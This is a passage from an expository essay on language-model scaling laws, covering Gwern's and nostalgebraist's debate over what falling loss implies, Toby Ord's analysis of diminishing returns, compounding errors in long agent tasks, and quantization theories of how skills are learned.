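Gwern did not find the thesis convincing by itself, and compared it to a magic trick. A model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but the argument does not show that training would reach that loss. The necessary signal might be so faint that a model would need more text than exists. The models might be far too small, or their design might stop them from learning abstractions at all. They might also keep learning facts and surface patterns without ever learning to reason.

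Some of these doubts arise because writers often give the result of a chain of reasoning without its steps. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* cites work for the claim that some complex multi-step tasks can't be learned from questions and answers alone, but can be when the training text spells out each step. Perfectly predicting either of two corpora could therefore require the same reasoning, even if only one made that reasoning practical to learn.

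GPT-3 persuaded Gwern that the thesis worked in practice. It could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which GPT-2 did poorly, and Gwern wrote that it had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to about 1.73. Those two figures appear to be in different units:

- For GPT-2, Gwern started from a perplexity of about 10 and took its base-2 logarithm, which gives 3.32 bits per token. The natural logarithm gives 2.30 nats.
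- For GPT-3, Gwern used a formula fitted to that model's family, 2.57 × *C*^−0.048, with *C* = 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. This gives 1.73, almost certainly in nats, since the 2020 compute law, which is in nats, gives 1.76 for the same compute.

The loss fell from 2.30 to 1.73 nats, or by about a quarter. This comparison is approximate because the two figures may come from different held-out text.

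The correction does not weaken Gwern's case. If GPT-3's new abilities came with a fall in loss of a quarter, then each bit of improvement brought more ability than Gwern thought. Gwern also projected that a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would reach a loss of 1.24, a further 28% fall. With matching units, that step is slightly larger than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, though the original figures made it look much smaller. The projection is doubtful because the formula sets no lower limit on loss. In the essay's question-and-answer passage, Gwern replies "I don't know" when asked what such a drop would bring.

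The human benchmark is a bigger problem for the thesis. At 4.3 characters per token, GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is about 0.58 bits per character, below the 0.7 that Gwern gave for people. The comparison is loose because the texts differ, but it fits the results of prediction games that Shlegeris and colleagues ran, in which people did poorly. Shlegeris and colleagues also rejected a human perplexity of 12 that Gwern had cited with reservations. That number came from asking people how human sentences sounded, fitting a curve to the ratings of sentences written by weak language models, and extending the curve far beyond those models.

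GPT-3 could predict text better than people on average and still reason worse, because a good memory for names can make up for poor logic in an average. Gwern's strongest version of the thesis rules this out by imagining a model that predicts every string of text as well as a person does. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), Gwern conceded that "something is clearly missing" from the simple account of pretraining and suggested that people do better on the tokens that matter most.

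### nostalgebraist's objection

The most direct reply to the thesis came from the blogger nostalgebraist, who has run a chatbot on a series of GPT models and read tens of thousands of samples from them. nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, split the enthusiasts' argument into four points:

1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data.
2. It might fall all the way to the entropy of the text.
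3. A model that captured every pattern in its text would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Achievable drops in loss make models smarter fast enough to matter.

He accepted everything except the last point. A perfect predictor could write a textbook on an obscure branch of mathematics, but we can't infer from this whether a noticeably smarter model would take ten times more compute or 10¹⁰⁰ times more. He also described a worse case, in which the most important abilities appear only in the last small reduction in loss before the entropy of text, a reduction too small to distinguish from noise on ordinary test sets. The last bits would then carry the hardest reasoning, but no developer would ever reach them.

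The enthusiasts inferred fast progress from GPT-3 seeming smarter than GPT-2, but nostalgebraist questioned how much smarter it was. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had fine-tuned on each task. Either prompting failed to bring out much of GPT-3's ability, or the extra size had added little. A larger model is also better at inferring the intended task from a prompt, which can look like greater skill at the task itself.

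He also gave grounds for doubting that models learn to reason last. Because loss is a logarithm, raising the probability of the right token from 1% to 2% lowers the loss by 1 bit, as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Training therefore rewards a model for fixing its worst predictions first. He expected a model to become passable at every skill early and then to improve at all of them together. An OpenAI paper had reported that small models answered "George Washington" whichever president they were asked for, while models with 3 billion parameters had learned the order. When nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 models a list of presidents with their dates, the smaller ones often had the right name among their ten most likely guesses, so some of the knowledge was there before it showed up in their answers.

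In the comments, nostalgebraist added that loss can keep falling without much reasoning. A language model can use simple patterns to store a great deal of text it doesn't understand, just as a file-compression program can shrink a mathematics treatise without understanding it. He expected models to have so much left to memorise that a weakness in abstract reasoning would not show on the loss curve for a long time.

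Nathan Lambert argues in his newsletter Interconnects that a small drop in loss could still bring a large gain in skill if errors compound. Suppose that a task takes 1,000 tokens and any wrong one ruins it. A model that is right 99.9% of the time on each token finishes 37% of attempts, and one that is right 99.99% of the time finishes 90%. If those percentages are also the probabilities the models give to the right token, the improvement lowers loss by only 0.0013 bits per token, or about 0.0003 bits per character. The gain comes from reliability on every step, so the last bits need not carry harder reasoning than the earlier ones. When a commenter made a similar argument, nostalgebraist replied that it matters only for tasks where the error rate is passing through the critical range. In real tasks, some mistakes are also harmless, and errors tend to cluster on the hard steps.

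### How the forecast has fared

Nostalgebraist used this objection to predict that larger models would be useful but banal, and would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. He expected them to get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but wrote that "little will come of it". He published the draft in November 2021, four months after writing it, and by then he no longer fully endorsed every claim in it.

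This was wrong as a forecast about language models. Models in 2026 prove open mathematical conjectures and finish long programming jobs, which GPT-3 could not do, and abstract reasoning is one of the main things people use them for.

The forecast's failure doesn't settle the argument about loss, because developers changed what they were scaling. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes how "scaling" went from meaning more parameters and data to meaning more RL, longer chains of reasoning and more computation when the model is used. nostalgebraist was writing about models that improved by predicting text, and Ivanov estimates that only about half of the recent improvement among open reasoning models came with lower loss. That is still far more than nostalgebraist's view would suggest. But RL may work better on models with lower loss, so pretraining alone might not have produced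 even that half.

### Observations that would separate the claims

An argument from perfect prediction can show that a model needs a skill in the limit, but not at what loss the model acquires it, because the argument does not establish the order in which training removes errors. Each of the three claims about the last bits therefore needs its own measurement, and all three measurements require researchers to label which tokens in a held-out text depend on reasoning.

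| Claim | What to measure | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning errors add few bits | The extra loss on reasoning tokens, averaged over the whole text | A very small total | A total that is a large part of the average loss |
| Models learn to reason last | Loss on reasoning tokens and on equally rare facts, at many points in one training run | Reasoning improves later than the facts | Both improve together, or reasoning improves first |
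| Most remaining reducible loss is reasoning | The share of the gap between a good model and a much better one that falls on reasoning tokens | More than half of the gap | Most of the gap falls on names, facts and style |

A test of whether models learn reasoning later than facts has to compare reasoning tokens with facts that appear equally often in the training text. Otherwise a reasoning skill might emerge late only because the text rarely requires it.

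Reasoning's share of the remaining loss is the hardest to measure, because nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. A much better model can stand in for a perfect predictor, but the difference in loss between it and the model being studied excludes any reasoning that neither can do. Even if reasoning accounts for little of that difference, it could account for most of the avoidable loss that both models still have.

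## What very small scaling exponents do and do not imply

Gwern and nostalgebraist disagreed about how much ability a small drop in loss brings. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, focused instead on the resources needed to achieve that drop. In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), he argued that the scaling laws which encouraged companies to build ever larger models describe very poor returns.

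In the 2020 law, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050. Ord defines accuracy *a* as 1/loss, so that higher is better, and solves for the compute *C*:

$$a \propto C^{0.05} \quad\Rightarrow\quad C = k\,a^{20}$$

Doubling accuracy, which means halving the loss, multiplies the compute needed by 2²⁰, or about a million. In the original chart, loss likewise falls from 6 to 3 nats as compute rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹ petaflop/s-days. By the same method, the data needed grows as roughly the 11th power of accuracy and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources needed to solve it grow as a fixed power of its size, but Ord notes that these powers are rarely above 3 in practice.

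He adds that better algorithms reduce the constant *k*, so reaching a given accuracy takes less compute, but the next doubling of accuracy still takes a million times more compute than the last.

Ord described the laws as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling", but he did not conclude that the companies had made a mistake. He gave several reasons why such scaling might be good enough. In 2020 the largest training runs were cheap compared with what a big company could afford, so there was room to multiply the cost thousands of times. A system that could do more than half of all human work would earn back an enormous investment. Profits might also rise much faster than accuracy, and if they rose faster than spending, a few companies would each invest as much as they could. Systems might eventually become good enough to improve themselves.

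The power of 20 also depends on using 1/loss to measure accuracy. In Ord's example, a million-fold increase in compute cuts the loss from 6 to 3 nats, which cuts perplexity from 403 to 20. The model is therefore twice as good by 1/loss and 20 times as good by perplexity, but neither is a measure of usefulness.

### The cost of halving the reducible loss

The 2020 law has no floor, so its exponent describes the whole loss. To find the cost of lowering only the reducible part, we can take the two shrinking terms of DeepMind's 2022 formula and divide compute between them in the best way:

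$$R = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},\qquad C = 6ND$$

Hoffmann and colleagues show that the best model size *N* then grows as *C* to the power β/(α+β), and the best number of tokens *D* as *C* to the power α/(α+β). Substituting these makes both terms shrink at the same rate, so the reducible loss *R* follows a power law of its own:

$$R \propto C^{-\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

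| Quantity and fit | Exponent | Effect of ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss, 2020 law | 0.050 | −11% | about 1,000,000 times |
| Reducible loss, DeepMind's published constants | 0.154 | −30% | about 90 times |
| Reducible loss, corrected constants | 0.178 | −34% | about 50 times |

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that halving "the amount of this error that's remaining" takes a million times as much compute. That figure applies to the total loss. If the remaining error means only the error that a better model could still remove, halving it takes closer to 50 or 90 times as much compute, which is about the increase from one GPT generation to the next (Ord puts that increase at 70 times).

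These compute estimates are uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.02 for each of the two exponents in their refit. If both exponents are higher by that much, halving the reducible loss takes about 40 times as much compute; if both are lower, it takes about 60 times as much. Extrapolation adds even more uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other versions of the formula that matched each set at least as well as the one the standard fitting method had returned. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training run. Between the most optimistic and most pessimistic versions, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of that spread comes from the standard method stopping short of the best fit, but on an artificial dataset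 even two nearly perfect fits differed by a factor of 75.

### Why the curve bends

Ord thought DeepMind's paper showed even worse scaling. When both axes are logarithmic, its curve of the lowest loss at each level of compute is not quite the straight line that a power law would give. He took this to mean that the compute needed for greater accuracy grows faster than any fixed power.

A constant floor alone can produce such a bend. The next table applies the corrected formula at 20 tokens per parameter, with compute increasing 100-fold from one row to the next. The first row and the last two lie outside the range of models that DeepMind trained.

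| Compute (operations) | Total loss | Change | Exponent of total loss over the step | Reducible loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10¹⁷ | 3.659 | | | 1.842 | |
| 5.9 × 10¹⁹ | 2.627 | −28% | 0.072 | 0.810 | −56% |
| 5.9 × 10²¹ | 2.173 | −17% | 0.041 | 0.356 | −56% |
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.974 | −9% | 0.021 | 0.157 | −56% |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.886 | −4% | 0.010 | 0.069 | −56% |
| 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.848 | −2% | 0.004 | 0.030 | −56% |

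The reducible loss falls by 56% at every step, but the total loss falls by less and less because the irreducible floor makes up a growing share of it. At any point, the exponent of the total loss equals γ times the reducible share of the loss, so it depends on where on the curve you measure it. The exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues found would fall between the first two steps here, which makes sense given that many of their models had fewer than 100 million parameters.

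DeepMind's data also depart from a straight line in a way that the floor does not explain. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grows slightly more slowly than a power of compute. Their formula cannot reproduce this, and they left it for later work.

In one respect, the floor makes Ord's case stronger. Half of Chinchilla's calculated loss would be 0.99 nats, far below the floor of 1.82, so no amount of compute could halve the loss. The typical probability of the correct token is 13.9% at Chinchilla's loss and 16.2% at the floor, which is the limit for that kind of text however much compute is used. If a model's usefulness rose in proportion to that probability, there would be little reason to keep scaling.

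### How small gains add up over many steps

Usefulness need not follow the average probability of a token, because errors can compound over a long task, as Lambert argued. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out how accuracy on a single step limits the length of such a task. They assume that the model gets each step right with the same probability *p*, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects one. It then completes *k* steps with probability *p^k*. Setting this equal to a required success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the longest task the model can do at that rate:

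$$p^{k}=s \quad\Rightarrow\quad k=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p},\qquad k_{50\%}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success | Success on 100 steps | Success on 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 22 steps | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.995 | 138 steps | 45 steps | 61% | 8% |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 223 steps | 90% | 61% |

Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times longer. When single-step accuracy *p* is close to 1, the task length at 50% success is about 0.69/(1 − *p*) steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length. For the length to keep doubling, accuracy must go from 99% to 99.5%, then to 99.75%, and so on, which on a chart of accuracy looks like a model that has nearly stopped improving.

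Sinha and colleagues then tested real models on a simple task that should test only reliability. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even though the task required the same knowledge and planning of every model. But when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

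Models that reason before answering did far better. When the task supplied all the words in one turn, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% success, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, those lengths would imply per-step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%, so a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy would produce an 18-fold difference in length.

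These experiments show that small differences in reliability can matter a great deal, but they don't measure loss. They compare models of different sizes, and the longest runs came from models with extra training in reasoning. A model that succeeds at adding up numbers may also still fail at work with many possible actions, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge.

### A constant failure rate for agents

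Ord applied the same mathematics to more realistic work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had tested AI agents, models that act through tools over many steps, on tasks that took people from seconds to hours. Their paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They summarised each agent by its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the agent completes half of the time.

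In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Its time horizon at 50% success is then a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Under this model, the longest task an agent can complete with 80% success should be about a third as long as the longest at 50%, and the longest at 99% only about one seventieth as long.

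A constant failure rate fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number. But its prediction for 80% success was a little optimistic. It implies that tasks must be about three times shorter than the time horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found that they had to be four to six times shorter. Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve and found that every model's failure rate seemed to fall during a task. For an agent to succeed 99% of the time, the typical value from Hamilton's fit implies that a task must be more than 1,000 times shorter than the time horizon. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% length about 20 times longer, so nobody knows how long a task these agents can do with high reliability.

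### Errors that are not independent

The *p^k* formula can underestimate how often a model completes a task without mistakes. Suppose a model makes 1,000 mistakes over 1,000 tasks of 100 steps each, so its accuracy per step is 99%. If the mistakes are independent, about 37% of the tasks contain none. If they come in clusters of ten, with each cluster inside a single task, at least 90% of the tasks contain none.

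Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. A model that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine mistakes out of ten can do tasks as long as those of a model that errs on 0.1% of steps and repairs none. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed attempts and found that a newer model was markedly better at this than an older one. Additional training could teach a model to check its work without changing its pretraining loss.

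Other effects make long tasks harder than the formula predicts. When Sinha and colleagues replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, the model made more mistakes afterwards. Larger models were more accurate after a long history of correct answers, but wrong answers in the history still affected them. Qwen models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

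*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) found that the same steps can become harder when they are part of a longer task. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, calculated a chain of numbers in which each depended on the one before. It got the first 24 right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task went on to 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Accuracy per step can therefore change with task length, so we can't reliably predict success on long tasks by measuring it on short ones and raising it to a power.

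Zhao also shows that we can't infer from a curve of success against task length whether failure becomes less likely as an agent works. Suppose some tasks are hard and others easy, and the failure rate is constant within each task. The agent fails most of the long hard tasks, so its successes on long tasks are mainly on easy ones, and the average failure rate appears to decline. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

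### From loss to accuracy on a step

To argue for scaling from the *p^k* formula, we also need to know how much a fall in loss reduces the errors that matter. The simplest assumption is that the error rate per step is proportional to the reducible loss. Ten times the compute would then make the longest feasible task 1.4 to 1.5 times longer, and doubling its length would take 50 to 90 times the compute. Returns to compute would therefore still diminish, even with compounding over many steps.

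This assumption also predicts slower progress than METR observed. Ord cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that compute was growing about fourfold a year and that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed by about a factor of three a year, for a combined twelvefold growth. At that pace, the length of feasible tasks would double every 19 to 22 months, but in METR's 2025 data it doubled about every seven months. Either errors on these tasks fell faster than the reducible loss, or much of the improvement came from something other than pretraining, such as RL and longer reasoning.

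There is little reason to expect capabilities to improve in simple proportion to the fall in loss. A step in a calculation usually has one right answer, so the lowest achievable loss on it is close to zero, and a model can become almost perfectly reliable at arithmetic even though the lowest achievable loss on web text is higher. Such steps are also rare in ordinary text, so a model could halve its errors on them with almost no effect on its average loss, as with the pronoun in Gwern's example.

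Even on a single token, a smaller drop in loss can improve accuracy more than a larger one. Suppose a model always picks its most likely answer, and gives the right answer a probability of 0.40 and a wrong one 0.45. If training raises the right answer's probability to 0.50, the loss on that token falls by 0.22 nats and the model's choice changes from wrong to right. If the right answer's probability instead rises from 0.60 to 0.90, the loss falls by 0.41 nats, but accuracy doesn't change because the model was already choosing that answer.

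### The price of loss and its worth

Returns per unit of compute diminish very quickly. With the corrected constants, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss. The next tenfold increase removes a third of a smaller amount and takes ten times as much compute, so each operation reduces the loss only about one fifteenth as much as before. Budgets can't grow tenfold indefinitely. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord argues that all gains of this kind are therefore temporary, and that rapidly growing budgets may be hiding weaknesses in how the models learn. He expects added compute's contribution to AI progress to fall by about half.

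The same curve shows steady progress when loss is plotted against time. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the reducible loss falls by about a third each year for as long as that growth lasts.

Ord's main evidence that the slowdown had already begun was GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the compute of GPT-4. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he pointed out that OpenAI had released it with little fanfare and soon announced plans to retire it. But the scaling law predicts only a modest improvement from a tenfold increase, so the lukewarm reception doesn't show that the law had failed. Ord is neutral on whether the law will hold. His claim in the 2026 thread was that scaling up pretraining was becoming less effective as a way to get useful abilities. Loss on OpenAI's code set has fallen faster since then, though not necessarily because of added compute.

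A developer can use the shape of a loss curve to estimate what the next reduction in loss will cost, but not what it will be worth. Suppose a company will use a system for a ten-step job only if it completes the job 99% of the time. By the *p^k* formula, a model with 99% accuracy per step succeeds 90% of the time and is worth nothing to that company, while one with 99.9% accuracy just qualifies. Another company that checks every result might pay almost as much for the weaker model as for the stronger one.

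In the same thread, Ben West cited an OpenAI blog post arguing that the value of its models was growing exponentially along with their cost. West noted that METR's results don't support this if a task that takes a person twice as long is simply worth twice as much in wages, because doubling the length of feasible tasks would then justify at most a doubling of cost. But West thought that assumption implausibly simple. OpenAI had published charts in which its compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. Ord accepted the figures but doubted that the compute had caused the revenue, since revenue also depends on competitors, prices and the supply of new customers. He thought it more likely that growing revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford, and he did not believe that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue.

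## Theories in which skills are learned in order of frequency

A scaling law predicts how much training resources must grow to lower loss by a given amount, but it does not show what a model learned to achieve this. In the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, a model learns separate skills one after another, starting with those needed most often to predict text, and the smooth loss curve is the sum of many small, abrupt drops.

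### The three assumptions

The unit of learning is a quantum, a name taken from Max Planck's packets of energy. It may be a fact, such as the capital of a country, or a procedure, such as adding two numbers. The theory assumes that:

1. Predicting text breaks down into a list of quanta, and a model has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first. A larger model gets further down the same list.
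3. The frequencies with which text calls for the quanta follow a power law, much as word frequencies do.

*Whence the Fractals in our Stars* points out that these theories usually assume the power law in the data without explaining its origin.

To get a formula, Michaud and colleagues add two simplifying assumptions: each token depends on at most one quantum, and every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount, Δ, on each token that depends on it. The most useful quantum is then the one that the most tokens depend on.

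### From frequencies to a power law

Number the quanta from the most common to the rarest, and let the *k*-th have the frequency

$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes all the frequencies add up to 1. A model that has learned the first *n* quanta pays an extra Δ on every token that needs one of the others. Replacing the sum over those missing quanta with an integral gives its loss:

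$$L(n)=L_\infty+\Delta\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty}p_k\;\approx\;L_\infty+\frac{\Delta}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}\int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk\;=\;L_\infty+\frac{\Delta}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The reducible loss follows a power law in the number of quanta, even though the model learns each quantum all at once.

Two more assumptions turn this into scaling laws. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model with *N* parameters has room for a number of quanta proportional to *N*, so the reducible loss falls as *N* to the power −α. For data, suppose that a model needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it. A corpus of *D* tokens contains about *D·p_k* examples of the *k*-th quantum, so the last one the model can learn is the one for which that number equals τ:

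$$D\,p_n=\tau\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\propto D^{1/(\alpha+1)}\quad\Rightarrow\quad L-L_\infty\propto D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

Michaud and colleagues get the same data exponent for a single pass over the training text by assuming that a quantum that appears half as often takes twice as many steps to learn.

With α = 0.34, DeepMind's exponent for parameters, a model with ten times the parameters can learn ten times as many quanta. Its reducible loss is then 46% (10^−0.34) of the smaller model's, and the last quantum it learns is 22 times (10^1.34) rarer than the last one the smaller model learned. Learning that many quanta also takes 22 times the data. With only ten times the data, the larger model learns 5.6 times as many quanta as the smaller one, and its reducible loss is 56% of the smaller model's.

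The next table works out the formula for this value of α, taking each token to need exactly one quantum.

| Quanta learned | Text calls for the newest one once in every | Share of tokens whose quantum is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37,000 tokens | 7.9% |
| 10,000 | 810,000 tokens | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 18 million tokens | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 390 million tokens | 0.8% |

Multiplying the last column by Δ gives the reducible loss. If Δ is 1 nat, the model with a million quanta has a reducible loss of about 0.008 nats per token.

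### How a small exponent can accompany many new skills

In this example, a model that goes from 100,000 quanta to a million learns 900,000 new skills, but its loss falls by less than 0.01 nats per token. Each new skill is needed too rarely to change the average loss much, as with the pronoun in Gwern's example.

The number of quanta a model learns depends on its parameter count, and the exponent α determines only how much those quanta reduce the loss. If α were 0.1, a model with ten times the parameters would still learn ten times as many quanta, but its reducible loss would be only 21% lower. A smaller exponent therefore means more new skills for a given proportional fall in loss. Halving the reducible loss takes 7.7 times as many quanta when α is 0.34 and about 1,000 times as many when it is 0.1. If a developer multiplies the parameters by ten with each generation and supplies enough data,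 the number of quanta also grows tenfold each time, while the drop in loss gets smaller.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that all quanta take up the same number of parameters. If rarer quanta instead take more, with the *k*-th needing a number proportional to *k*, the total for *n* quanta grows as *n*², and ten times the parameters gives only 3.2 times the quanta. If the frequencies also fall faster, with α = 0.68, the reducible loss still drops to 46%. Two theories of learning can thus predict identical loss curves but very different numbers of new skills, so the loss curve alone doesn't determine how many skills a model has learned.

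### When rare skills are also valuable

The quantization model explains why the skills a language model learns late should be rare, but not why anyone should want them. The language model learns skills in order of how often they are needed to predict text, multiplied by how much they reduce the loss each time, regardless of what users need.

If people asked for skills exactly as often as predicting web text requires them, and valued every use equally, the benefit of each increase in model size would shrink as fast as the reduction in loss does. A million new quanta would be worth almost nothing, because users would almost never need them.

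Rare skills are worth more when a particular group of users needs them often. A bookkeeping rule might come up once in ten million tokens of web text but in 2% of the questions from a firm of accountants. Learning it lowers the average loss by a ten-millionth of Δ and corrects the model's answers to those questions. Skills that few people have may also command a higher price. And a long job can need dozens of skills at once, in which case the model can't do the job until it has learned the last of them.

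But the same list contains the error codes of discontinued printers. These are as rare as the bookkeeping rule, and learning them lowers the loss by the same amount, though hardly anyone will pay for that knowledge. We can't infer economic value from the number of quanta without knowing what share of them belongs to each kind, which the theory does not specify.

Frequency also depends on the choice of training text, so developers can make a valuable skill more common in the training data than it is on the web. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) suggests that adding more examples of a target task may be a cheaper way to teach it than building a larger model.

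### Skills that are common but hard

In a January 2026 essay, Michaud allowed that some mechanisms may often be useful for predicting text but hard to learn, so models acquire them late. This would make late learning weaker evidence that a skill is rarely needed. A skill that appears only in the largest models might be useful on almost every page of text.

Huang and colleagues derive a more general order in a simplified setting. Their network learns many tasks at once, each made up of features that contribute different amounts to the answer. They prove that the best network with room for *N* features keeps the *N* with the highest utility, which is the frequency of the task times the weight of the feature within it. Suppose the tenth feature of a common task has a hundredth of the weight of its first, and another task is 50 times rarer but its first feature has the same weight as the common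 task's first. Relative to the common task's first feature, the rare task's first feature has a utility of 1/50 and the common task's tenth has a utility of 1/100, so the network would start on the rare task before it had mastered the common one.

A small model may never learn the features at the end of this list, however long it trains. The corrected DeepMind formula implies a similar limit. Even with unlimited data, a model with 7 billion parameters would have a parameter penalty of 0.182 nats, which is more than Chinchilla's total reducible loss of 0.157 nats.

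Huang and colleagues attribute the obstacle to interference. When a small network trains on an example of a rare task, its parameters change slightly, but updates from common tasks undo the change before the next example arrives. A wider network learns the common tasks almost completely, so their updates become weak and progress on the rare task can accumulate.

The researchers tested this on OLMo, a family of open language models, with sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They invented two tasks, comparing and adding made-up symbols, and mixed examples into ordinary training text at rates from about 1,000 per batch to one in every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. They also solved held-out examples, so they had learned the rule rather than memorized the answers. Models did worse when 100 examples appeared in every hundredth batch than when one appeared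 in every batch, although the total was the same.

The experiment supports the claim that size helps with rare skills. It does not test whether a common skill can be learned late because it is hard, since Huang and colleagues found difficulty too hard to define for language tasks and varied only frequency. For that part of their argument, they rely on the simplified network.

### Skills that wait for other skills

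The quantization model treats quanta as independent, so its ranking by frequency leaves out prerequisites, such as a student's need to learn subtraction before long division. A prerequisite can delay the learning of a common skill. Learning the prerequisite may also reduce loss only slightly by itself while making several other skills possible.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, found that networks often learn skills in strict sequence. This can happen because some skills depend on others or because some are much more common. When they trained a network on two unrelated puzzles, one ten times as common as the other, the rarer one took only about twice as long to learn, rather than ten times as long. The network began to make rapid progress on the rarer puzzle once it had learned the common one.

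The training algorithm can produce this pattern. The pattern was clearest with an algorithm that uses only the sign of the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the loss. Until the model has learned the common skill, that skill's larger gradient determines nearly every sign. After that, the rarer skill determines the signs, and the model learns it in full-size steps. Adam, which most developers use, behaves partly in this way.

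If each skill takes the same time to learn regardless of its frequency, the number of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of training steps. The reducible loss then falls as a power law in steps with exponent α, the same as for parameters, instead of the lower exponent α/(α+1). Liu and colleagues present this "Domino model" as a simplification. When they trained neural networks on an artificial set of 500 tasks, the best-performing settings gave exponents between the two predictions.

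### New abilities from combinations

Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal gave a different account of new abilities in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). They assume that each piece of text draws on a few basic skills, chosen at random, and that a model's excess loss on a piece reflects its errors on questions about that piece. When the excess loss falls, the model must become more reliable at most of the skills, because each skill is spread at random over many pieces of text.

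The theory's main result is about tasks that need several skills at once. It predicts that if the excess loss halves, the model will handle pairs of skills as well as it previously handled single ones. This is roughly because a model that fails 4% of the time on each skill fails on about 8% of tasks that need two, and halving its error rate on each skill brings that down to about 4%.

A model can learn to combine skills without training on every combination. A thousand skills form about 500,000 pairs and 41 billion groups of four, far too many for the training text to cover well. A modest fall in loss could therefore bring many new abilities even if the model learned no new basic skill, in which case counting quanta would understate the gain.

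The theory takes the scaling law as given and does not explain the exponent. Its conclusion also depends on improvement being spread reasonably evenly across all skills. If a fall in loss came entirely from better recall of names, for example, the model would be no better at combining steps of an argument.

### Memorisers and smooth curves

A learner can follow the same power law without acquiring anything that we would call a skill. In *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), Marcus Hutter analysed one that simply stores the answer to every case it has seen. After *D* examples, the probability that it has not yet met the *k*-th case is (1 − *p_k*)^*D*, so its expected error is

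$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}p_k\,(1-p_k)^D\;\propto\;D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

when the frequencies follow the power law above. This is also the data exponent of the quantization model, in effect with τ equal to 1. As *On the origin of neural scaling laws* notes, Hutter's analysis includes no neural network and so gives no law for parameters. But it shows that a power law in data can't distinguish a model that is learning general procedures from one that is filling in a table.

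In 2020, Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan explained the exponent for parameters without assuming separate skills. They treated a network as an approximation to a smooth function on a space of *d* dimensions, where *d* is the number of independent ways the data vary. With *N* parameters, the network can divide that space into about *N* cells, each with sides proportional to *N*^(−1/*d*). Fitting a linear function in each cell leaves an error proportional to the square of the side, and squaring that error gives a loss proportional to *N*^(−4/*d*). An exponent of 0.34 corresponds to about 12 dimensions.

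On this account, a larger model becomes slightly more accurate everywhere without gaining any particular new skill. The account is hard to apply to language because tokens are discrete and have no obvious smooth space of this kind, as *On the origin of neural scaling laws* points out.

### Predicting an exponent from text

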